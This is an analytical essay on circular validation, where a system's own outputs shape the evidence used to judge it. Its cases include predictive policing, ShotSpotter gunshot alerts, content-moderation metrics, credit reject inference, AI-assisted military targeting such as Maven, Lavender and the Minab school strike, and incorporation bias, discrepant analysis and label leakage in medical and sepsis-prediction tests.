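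A study of Oakland fed police records into PredPol's algorithm and listed the areas it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. PredPol had said that leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", but location can carry much of the same information. The Markup (2021), which reported the company's statement, also noted that the Oakland study did not use any forecasts PredPol had issued.

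Lum and Isaac tested for feedback in a simulation by adding 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra crimes in the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The 20 per cent increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but not whether they do.

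Critics raised three objections, which Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group:

- PredPol learned from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that reports can be as uneven as arrests.
- People do not always take drugs at home, where the estimate placed them. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. The feedback result did not depend on the estimate anyway.
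- PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum said they had chosen it because health surveys offered an outside source to compare with police records.

The last objection is the most serious. PredPol told Mic that it left out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Burglaries usually enter the records because victims call the police, so the loop is much weaker for burglary.

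A field experiment in Los Angeles gives some support to the company's side. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed arrests from a trial in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 target areas, chosen at random from one drawn up by the algorithm and one by a police analyst. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm and analyst days. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days, but crime there was also higher, and the share of crimes that led to an arrest was similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

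Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who had access to the same police records, so it could not reveal any bias that both maps shared. It ran for less than nine months in each division and was not designed to detect a slow drift in patrols. The trial is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts did. No one has proven that a runaway loop has ever happened in a real city.

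### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter, which more than 170 police departments use, listens for gunfire through microphones placed around a city. Software picks out suspicious bangs and estimates where they came from. An employee of SoundThinking, the company formerly called ShotSpotter, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

ShotSpotter advertised 97 per cent accuracy with 0.5 per cent false positives, figures "derived directly from police department reporting". Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company paid for, examined about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and put accuracy at 97.69 per cent and false alerts at 0.36 per cent. But the auditors worked from the company's own list of errors, so a false alert counted as correct unless police suspected a mistake and reported it, and the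 company agreed.

Edgeworth Analytics recognised that some departments might rarely report errors. When it excluded those that reported least from its analysis, measured accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Excluding them addresses differences between departments, but not false alerts that no department can recognise. Suppose 300 of 1,000 alerts involve no gunfire, and officers can establish this in only ten cases, perhaps because they find spent fireworks. Even if they report all ten, the company's figures will show 99 per cent accuracy. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) concluded that the company's methods did not provide "a reasonable level of scientific rigor".

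*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) looked instead at what officers found when they arrived. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of 50,176 alerts over 17 months, or 9.1 per cent. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9 per cent.

In June 2024 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* reported similar results. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent) and judged 47 unfounded (5 per cent). They could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The unfounded alerts alone give a rate more than ten times the false-alert rate in the company's figures. These data cover one city and one month, but they suggest that many of the false alarms police recognise never reach the company's list.

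New York's contract measured performance with a formula that made matters worse:

performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

ShotSpotter's score counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in January 2022, the system sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, which gave it a score of 84 per cent. Another 100 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 91 per cent and met the 90 per cent target. The score also leaves out any missed shooting that police did not learn about from a 911 call or a patrol.

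The company rejects the auditors' approach. SoundThinking (2024) told the comptroller that a lack of evidence does not show that no shooting occurred. Revolvers do not eject their casings, shooters may pick casings up, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company supplied recordings of alerts that police had not confirmed and said that even an untrained listener could hear gunshots in them. New York police also objected that later investigation might confirm more shootings, but they did not track whether it did.

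These are fair objections to treating every unconfirmed alert as false, but they do not establish the 97 per cent figure. Because the company selected the recordings, they show that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but not how many. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking also argues that an alert is itself "digital evidence that gunfire occurred". That is circular as a defence of the system's accuracy. The recordings behind the alerts are better evidence, especially if people listen to a random selection without knowing how the company classified them.

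SoundThinking adds that police would stop trusting the system if it kept sending them on pointless trips. But an officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell whether a shooter has left or nobody fired a gun.

Another part of the defence may be circular. The company says most gunfire goes unreported, which would explain why so many alerts have no matching 911 call. Edgeworth Analytics' audit opens with a Brookings Institution figure that 88 per cent of gunshot incidents go unreported, but the Brookings study used ShotSpotter data. If the study treated alerts as gunfire, it would have counted any false alarms as unreported shootings, raising the figure.

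If police labelled the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, between 13 per cent and 95 per cent of New York's June 2023 alerts involved real gunfire. The lower figure includes only the confirmed alerts, and the higher one includes all but the unfounded alerts. Neither the company's method nor the auditors' narrows that range much.

### Posts that stay up

Social media platforms have published a similar figure, the "proactive rate". It is the share of posts removed for rule violations that the platform's own systems found before any user complained. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts for hate speech, 950 of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 95 per cent. If another 9,000 hate speech posts stay up, the software has found 950 out of 10,000, a sensitivity of 9.5 per cent. The proactive rate would still be 95 per cent however many posts stayed up, because it counts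 only removed posts.

The proactive rate can even improve when moderation gets worse. If the platform hides its complaint button and users' complaints lead to ten removals instead of 50, the rate rises to 99 per cent (950 out of 960) while 40 more posts stay up. The rate measures only how much of the platform's enforcement depends on users' complaints. To find out how much it misses, a platform needs people to review a random sample of what users see, including posts that nobody has flagged.

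### Loans that nobody made

Lenders have long known about selective labels. They estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. One simple method, pseudo-labelling, fills in the missing outcomes with the current model's own predictions, so it cannot show that the model was wrong to reject anyone.

Another method assumes that rejected applicants default at, say, twice the rate of accepted ones with the same score. That may be sensible, but the lender cannot tell from its own records whether the right multiple is one, two or four. Some lenders look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from competitors. This provides real outcomes, but only for people whom another lender accepted. Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject is the most informative method and also the most expensive.

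Lending also shows several ways a decision can affect the data later used to evaluate it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts their feedback loops into five types, three of which it illustrates with loans.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system next | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
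| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only from people it accepted |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

Random lending addresses the model loop but not the outcome loop. Suppose a lender charges a borrower 25 per cent interest because its software predicts default, and the borrower, who could have repaid the loan at 10 per cent, defaults. The lender sees the outcome, and it matches the prediction, but the records don't show whether the borrower was already high-risk or the interest rate caused the default. To find out, the lender would have to vary the interest rate among borrowers with the same predicted risk.

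## What has circular validation done in military targeting?

Armed forces usually produce most of the evidence about their own strikes. Outsiders may not reach a bombed site for weeks, if at all, so early reports of what the bombs hit come mainly from the attacker.

### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From late 1967 the US Air Force ran Igloo White, a network of about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Most of the sensors detected sound or ground vibrations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Analysts at a base in Thailand used two IBM computers to work out where truck convoys were heading, and aircraft bombed the zone where they expected the trucks to be. An Air Force general told reporters in 1971, "We never actually 'see' the trucks". Wind, thunder and frogs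 also set off the sensors.

The Air Force's claims rose steeply:

| Dry season | Trucks reported destroyed or damaged |
|---|---:|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 |

These figures do not show how many of the trucks the sensors had found. The claims came mainly from pilots, so the essay *Kill Chain* goes too far when it calls the system's own output "the only measure of its performance". But the pilots were judging their own attacks, often in the dark or through trees.

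The circularity is clearer in the estimates of enemy traffic. Project CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history series, describes Igloo White as the "prime source" for estimates of supplies moving into, through and out of the bombed area. The same centre also used sensor data to propose targets. *Summary of Moose/Lowenstein Report on Laos* outlines a 1971 Senate staff report that put the share of supplies getting through at 10 per cent, down from 33 per cent a year earlier.

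If the sensors supplied that figure, every road they missed made the bombing look more successful. Suppose 100 truckloads enter on a road with sensors, ten leave on another road with sensors, and 60 leave on a new road without any. The sensors will show 10 per cent getting through when the true figure is 70 per cent. North Vietnam was building a mile or two of new road a day at the peak of the bombing, and Igloo White missed entire routes. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached the South after travelling the whole trail undetected.

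### Checking the truck count

Few officials believed the truck figures. Senate staff wrote in April 1971 that most officials, even Air Force officers, took about 30 per cent off. One reason was that the last year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. (*Kill Chain* credits the CIA with this objection.)

The objection is weaker than it sounds because a year's total could exceed the number of trucks in North Vietnam at any one time. The country kept importing trucks, and its mechanics could repair damaged ones, which pilots might then hit and count again.

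The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) used a better test, which compared losses with imports and stocks. Intelligence agencies had already reduced the Air Force's claims with a formula:

effective losses = 75% of trucks reported destroyed + 25% of trucks reported damaged

This gave an estimate of about 47,600 trucks lost between 1965 and 1971. Over the same years, North Vietnam imported an estimated 36,400 trucks, and its stock grew from 10,000–12,000 to 18,000–23,000. Even assuming the highest starting stock and the lowest final stock, it could have lost only about 30,400 trucks (12,000 + 36,400 − 18,000). The CIA recognised that its import figures might be too low, but they would have to be nearly 50% higher to account for the estimated losses.

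The CIA memo shows that the agencies counted 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed, although Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the formula as a 75 per cent discount on the pilots' claims. In 1971 the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 trucks destroyed and 7,000 damaged. The formula reduced this combined total to 15,200 effective losses, a cut of about 40 per cent.

A fixed discount cannot correct for an error that changes over time. If pilots had started claiming twice as many trucks for the same damage, the adjusted losses would have doubled too. The CIA nevertheless wrote that there was "no doubt" losses were rising, and cited the adjusted figures. It had some other reasons to think so, including the arrival of more effective aircraft, but its estimate of the size of the increase came from the pilots' claims.

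Air Force historian Eduard Mark later partly defended the Air Force's claims about the number of trucks it had destroyed in Laos. He found that the number roughly matched how many trucks North Vietnam had imported. This did not prove the claims, he wrote, but it meant there was no gross discrepancy that would discredit them outright. The comparison is sensible because the import figures don't depend on what pilots saw. However, the match seems to require higher imports than the CIA knew of in 1972. On the agency's figures for 1969 to 1971, the Air Force reported about 32,600 trucks destroyed, nearly twice the 16,700 imported.

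The Air Force also flew daytime reconnaissance to look for wrecks. *Kill Chain* recounts that when the flights failed to find them, Air Force personnel joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater". North Vietnamese crews may have cleared some of the wreckage, so the missing wrecks don't show how many trucks were destroyed. The claims were probably much too high, although American aircraft certainly destroyed many trucks.

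In later wars the US military demanded more evidence. During the 1991 Gulf War, a pilot's claim needed support from cockpit video or other imagery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue*. After the Kosovo war in 1999, a 200-person team reviewed the claimed hits. Imagery is a better check than rereading the pilot's report because it can show that a vehicle the pilot claimed to have hit is intact.

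### When software assesses its own strikes

Software can also interpret those pictures, but if the same software chose the target, the validation is circular again. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone footage and other imagery. Its algorithms now feed Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines intelligence from many sources and takes proposed targets through the steps towards approval.

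Suppose recognition software labels 100 objects as missile launchers, of which 70 are real and 30 are decoys, and aircraft hit them all. If the same software examines pictures taken afterwards, it may mistake the wrecked decoys for wrecked launchers, for the same reason it misidentified them before the strike. It will then report 100 launchers destroyed, and its measured precision will be 100 per cent instead of the true 70.

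Decoys, snow and dense foliage are known to hinder Maven, and its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where weather changes the landscape quickly, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm. A second program would help only if it made different mistakes, for example because it used another type of sensor or had been trained on sites that people had visited.

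Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes military AI as several algorithms "chained together", each with flaws that feed into the next. She was discussing *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's joint report with Airwars. A damage assessment at the end of such a chain can catch earlier errors only if it uses evidence that the earlier stages did not have.

Even a perfect assessment of physical damage does not show whether the target was the right one. In 2003 Marc Garlasco, who led the Pentagon's high-value targeting for the invasion of Iraq, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. *Kill Chain* reports that the bombs were precise but none killed its intended target. Aerial photographs could have shown a direct hit every time. Garlasco then left the Pentagon for Human Rights Watch and went to Iraq, where he stood in the crater of a strike he had targeted.

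Counting strikes is easier than finding out what they achieved, and a strike on the wrong building still adds to the count. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

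### Who counts as a civilian

Casualty figures have a similar weakness. An attacker who targets a person as a fighter may record that person as a fighter after the strike, unless someone else proves otherwise.

Suppose strikes kill 100 people, of whom 70 are fighters and 30 are civilians. The attacker records everyone as a fighter unless it receives convincing evidence otherwise, and it receives such evidence for six of the civilians. Its records will put the civilian share at 6 per cent, when the true share is 30 per cent. If families managed to submit evidence for only three, the recorded share would fall to 3 per cent, even though the strikes had killed the same people.

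A strike in Iraq shows how much a correction can depend on people outside the military. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Local reports put civilian deaths at up to three. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car that the US hit. His brother identified the remains, and the Pentagon sent the family a letter of condolence.

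Even after al-Rawi was accepted to be a civilian, it was still unclear why he had been killed. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had said at the time that machine learning helped identify the targets. When Airwars and the *Independent* asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that its technology chief had described.

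The second answer undermines the first. It also makes it impossible to calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong:

error rate = AI-assisted strikes that hit the wrong target / all AI-assisted strikes

Both numbers require a record of which strikes used AI. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, 400 of them with AI, and investigators find that 20 hit the wrong target. If nobody knows which of the 20 used AI, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent with AI and from 0 to 3.3 per cent without it, so AI might have caused all the errors or prevented many. If nobody knows how many strikes used AI either, investigators can't calculate even these ranges.

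Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments, and none of them examined the technology used to select the target. Recording which strikes used AI looks feasible, because the agency that runs Maven already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. Such a record would show how many strikes were AI-assisted, but investigators would still need independent evidence of which ones were wrong.

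### Lavender's 90 per cent

Lavender is an Israeli system that picks out people in Gaza who appear to have links to Hamas. At one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent of them correct.

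The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts examine each target independently. But one intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Twenty seconds is hardly enough time for an analyst to look for evidence beyond what is already on the screen.

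If the officers' account is right, the 90 per cent figure measures precision. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have had no such link. A sample of several hundred is large enough for a rough estimate if staff chose it at random. With 300 names, for example, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, which puts the number wrongly listed between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

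That margin accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the checkers, who worked for the army whose system they were checking, were always right. If they relied on the same phone records or informants as the system, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. If only 80 per cent of the names were correct and the checkers wrongly confirmed half of the rest, they would still report 90 per cent accuracy, but 7,400 people would be wrongly listed, twice as many as that figure implies. A larger sample from the same files would narrow the margin but would not remove this error.

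The result also depends on what counts as correct. A link to Hamas could mean commanding a fighting unit, working in a government office or sharing a phone with a relative. A broad definition raises the measured precision. Checking that someone is a member also does not establish that they are a lawful target.

Like the insurer's investigations, the sample covered only flagged cases, so the army cannot use it to estimate how many fighters the system missed. Precision can also fall after the check. Suppose a first list of 10,000 names is 90 per cent correct, and the army then lowers the threshold to add 27,000 more, of which 70 per cent are correct. Overall precision drops to about 75 per cent. People also change phones and lend them to others, so a link that was correct one month may be wrong the next. The army would have to repeat the check to notice either problem.

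Finally, the 90 per cent is the reported share of names that were correct. Even if a name is correct, the person may not be in the building when it is struck, and other people may be. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many of the dead were fighters.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the head of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

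Reported death tolls differ:

- Reuters (2026) cited Iran's ambassador, who said in March that 150 students had died.
- O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children.
- Airwars established the names of 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger, as described in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).
- A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 had died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives both figures.
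- Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the toll at 175 or more, and *Kill Chain* at between 175 and 180.

The Airwars count has the firmest basis because it lists individuals, though it may omit people nobody could identify. The UN mission's identical figures strongly support that count if its investigators gathered them separately, but much less so if they used the same list.

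The best-supported explanation for the strike is outdated data. The school's site had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to The New York Times (2026). Just Security notes that several news outlets reported that a preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to an old classification by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The inquiry is not public.

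An analyst had noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. According to *Kill Chain*, nobody had updated the database since at least 2013, while The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old.

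Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear what the reviewers consulted. The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind the targets. If each review started from the same entry, several reviews added little more than one would have, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### What role did AI play?

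There are conflicting accounts of AI's part in the strike. O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who instead blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. They said the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site already on file.

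Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, identified the school as a target. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes.

The accounts could all be partly right. A person could have entered the classification years ago, Maven could have processed it as designed, and an officer could have trusted the result too much. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether the software recommended or ranked this building, or what the officer who approved the strike saw.

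If the software took the building's classification from the old entry, a high ranking would have added no evidence that the building was military. The software would have ranked a school and a real naval facility with the same entry equally highly, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. A busy reviewer could still easily mistake the ranking for independent confirmation.

Speed makes this mistake more likely. *Kill Chain* reports that exercises with Maven aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour from a team of 20, or 72 seconds per decision for each person. The essay contrasts this with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when British officers led some shifts in the air operations centre under stricter rules and stopped to reconsider the risks. Those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. This suggests that slower review by people with different rules can help,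 but the British and American shifts may have handled different targets.

Mistakes like the one in Minab happened before these systems existed, and removing the software would not have corrected the database. Crootof cites, as an earlier example, a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

### Could AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and a closer look at satellite images would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. Air Force Times notes that the school also had a website. Finding this information didn't require advanced AI, but software can run such checks on thousands of sites.

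How well this works depends on which sources the software checks. Suppose a list contains 1,000 military sites, ten of which have become schools or clinics. A program compares every entry with public maps and listings. It correctly flags eight of the ten, but also wrongly flags 50 of the 990 real military sites. Investigating all 58 warnings at half an hour each would take analysts 29 hours, or about an hour and a half for each member of a team of 20. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend to find eight schools and clinics.

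The program also makes the other entries more trustworthy. Before the search, 1 per cent of the sites on the list were civilian, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the 942 that it did not flag. If the program only read the military's own database, it would flag none of the ten civilian sites, and the share would stay at 1 per cent. A program that compared entries with seven-year-old imagery might do no better.

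Analysts could still undo the benefit if they judge each warning by looking up the site in the old database, because they would dismiss all eight correct warnings. The records would then list all 58 warnings as false alarms, and someone might reasonably decide to switch the program off.

The military has moved in the direction Albergotti suggests. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and the military has added more public information to its targeting process. These changes are improvements if the added sources are current and people have time to investigate the flagged inconsistencies.

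Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine made the decision. Checking the new warnings would mean investigating a random sample of sites, including ones Maven did not flag, to find out how many schools remain on the military's lists.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself. A warning that a building is a school may stop one strike, but the next planner will find the same building listed as a military site unless a person also changes the entry.

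## When is a medical test judged by a standard it helped to set?

Doctors often cannot be certain whether a patient has a disease, so researchers compare a new test with a diagnosis based on several pieces of evidence. If that evidence included the new test's result, the comparison is partly circular and tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

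Even a useless test can look accurate if it helps set the standard it is judged by. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease whenever at least two of three tests are positive, and all three tests are no better than coin tosses. Each test disagrees with the diagnosis only when the other two both give the opposite result, which happens a quarter of the time. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 75 per cent.

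*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. Its reference standard was the decision to operate on the shunt, which surgeons would normally make after looking at the scans. The bias can also favour an older test over a new one. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reports that in 10 of 18 studies of a blood test for sepsis in newborns, the reference standard included the rival test.

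One remedy is to hide the new test's result from the people making the diagnosis, but they may then get more diagnoses wrong. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial of two types of bowel scan, faced this choice with its expert panel. A compromise is for the panel to reach a diagnosis without the scans, then look at them and revise it. The number of changed diagnoses then sets an upper limit on the bias. If the panel changed five in 100, seeing the scans could have raised the scans' measured accuracy by at most five percentage points. The METRIC researchers judged this two-stage process too slow and labour-intensive for a trial of their size.

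### Retesting only the disagreements

In the 1990s laboratories began using tests that detect chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by copying its DNA. The usual reference standard was culture, which means growing the organism from a sample. Culture misses some infections, so a DNA test that found them appeared to be giving false positives.

Many researchers dealt with this through discrepant analysis. They retested only the samples on which the DNA test and culture disagreed, often using another DNA test, and accepted the new result as the truth.

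Suppose 100 of 1,000 women are infected. Culture finds 70 of the infections and raises no false alarms. The new test finds 80 and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 uninfected women. If the two tests miss infections independently, the results are:

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| New test positive | 56 | 42 |
| New test negative | 14 | 888 |

Of the 42 apparent false alarms, 24 are real infections and 18 are actual false alarms. The 888 samples negative on both tests include six missed infections.

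Retesting can turn some of the 42 apparent false alarms into correct positives, and some of the 14 apparent misses into correct negatives. It cannot turn an apparent success into an error, because nobody retests the successes. If x of the 42 and y of the 14 change, the estimates become:

sensitivity = (56 + x) / (56 + x + 14 − y)

specificity = (888 + y) / (888 + y + 42 − x)

Both can only rise or stay the same, whatever the second test is. Suppose the second test is another DNA test that confirms all 24 real infections but repeats nine of the 18 false alarms and misses seven of the 14 infections that the first one missed.

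| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| True value | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Compared with culture | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| Disagreements settled by a perfect test | 85.1% | 98.0% |
| Disagreements settled by the second DNA test | 92.7% | 99.0% |

Hadgu (1996) warned in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the estimates are too high even if a perfect test settles the disagreements. In this example, the perfect test never examines the six infections that both tests missed, so they still count as correct negatives.

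Schachter, Stamm and Quinn replied to the article with *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis* (*The Lancet*, 1996). Defenders of the method claimed that its specificity estimates were usually less biased than those from culture alone, and only slightly biased. Hadgu rejected this claim in *Discrepant analysis* (1999), using a published example in which the method greatly overestimated both sensitivity and specificity. He also objected in principle to letting a new test help determine who has the disease.

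The defenders' claim is correct for the perfect test in the table, where specificity comes out at 98.0 per cent. It is much less convincing when the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If a laboratory also retested a random sample of the agreements, it could apply the correction used for partial verification bias. But there are only six missed infections among 888 samples, so it would have to retest hundreds to find more than one or two.

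The size of the effect varies. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, discrepant analysis raised a DNA test's sensitivity only from 93.6 to 94.5 per cent, but raised its specificity from 88.6 to 93.6 per cent and its precision from 71.0 to 84.3 per cent. Some of that increase may come from correcting errors in the reference standard. The researchers also repeated the DNA test on the disputed samples and got the same results every time, but this consistency doesn't show that the results were correct.

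*Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review of tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, warns that discrepant analysis may have inflated published accuracy figures. A better approach is to investigate disagreements without changing the score, as researchers did in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*. When the reference standard is imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting how often two tests agree, without calling the result sensitivity or specificity.

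### Predicting sepsis after the doctor has noticed it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop it. No single test identifies sepsis, and evaluators usually use hospital records to determine which patients had it.

Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis, requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. In patient records, an infection counts as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If they missed the infection and did neither, the patient does not count as having sepsis. Software that correctly warned about this patient would therefore appear to have raised a false alarm.

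The software and the definition also use some of the same measurements. If a faulty laboratory machine makes a patient's kidneys seem to be failing, the error can raise the software's risk score and help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The records would then show a successful prediction.

A more serious problem arises when the software responds to clinicians' suspicions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors give antibiotics to 45 of them and to 95 of the other 950. A program that flags everyone on antibiotics has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent and an AUROC of 0.90, but the doctors learn nothing new from it. Researchers call this label leakage.

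In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues looked for label leakage in the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input and updated each patient's risk score every 20 minutes. The researchers examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They scored each stay by its highest prediction, first over the whole stay and then only up to certain points. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

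| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*).

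Some of the fall occurred because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is what label leakage would produce. The scoring method may also have contributed. If patients without sepsis kept all their scores until discharge, they had more chances to get a high one than patients whose scores stopped at the first treatment. That could explain why the AUROC of Epic's model fell below 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

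*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which examined two emergency departments in 2023, also suggests that the model's warnings often came too late. It found a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Counting only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis lowered the range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on clinicians' orders. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

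Staff in that study could see the new model's alerts, which may have led them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders could have helped patients meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version. That is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, which could have had the same effect.

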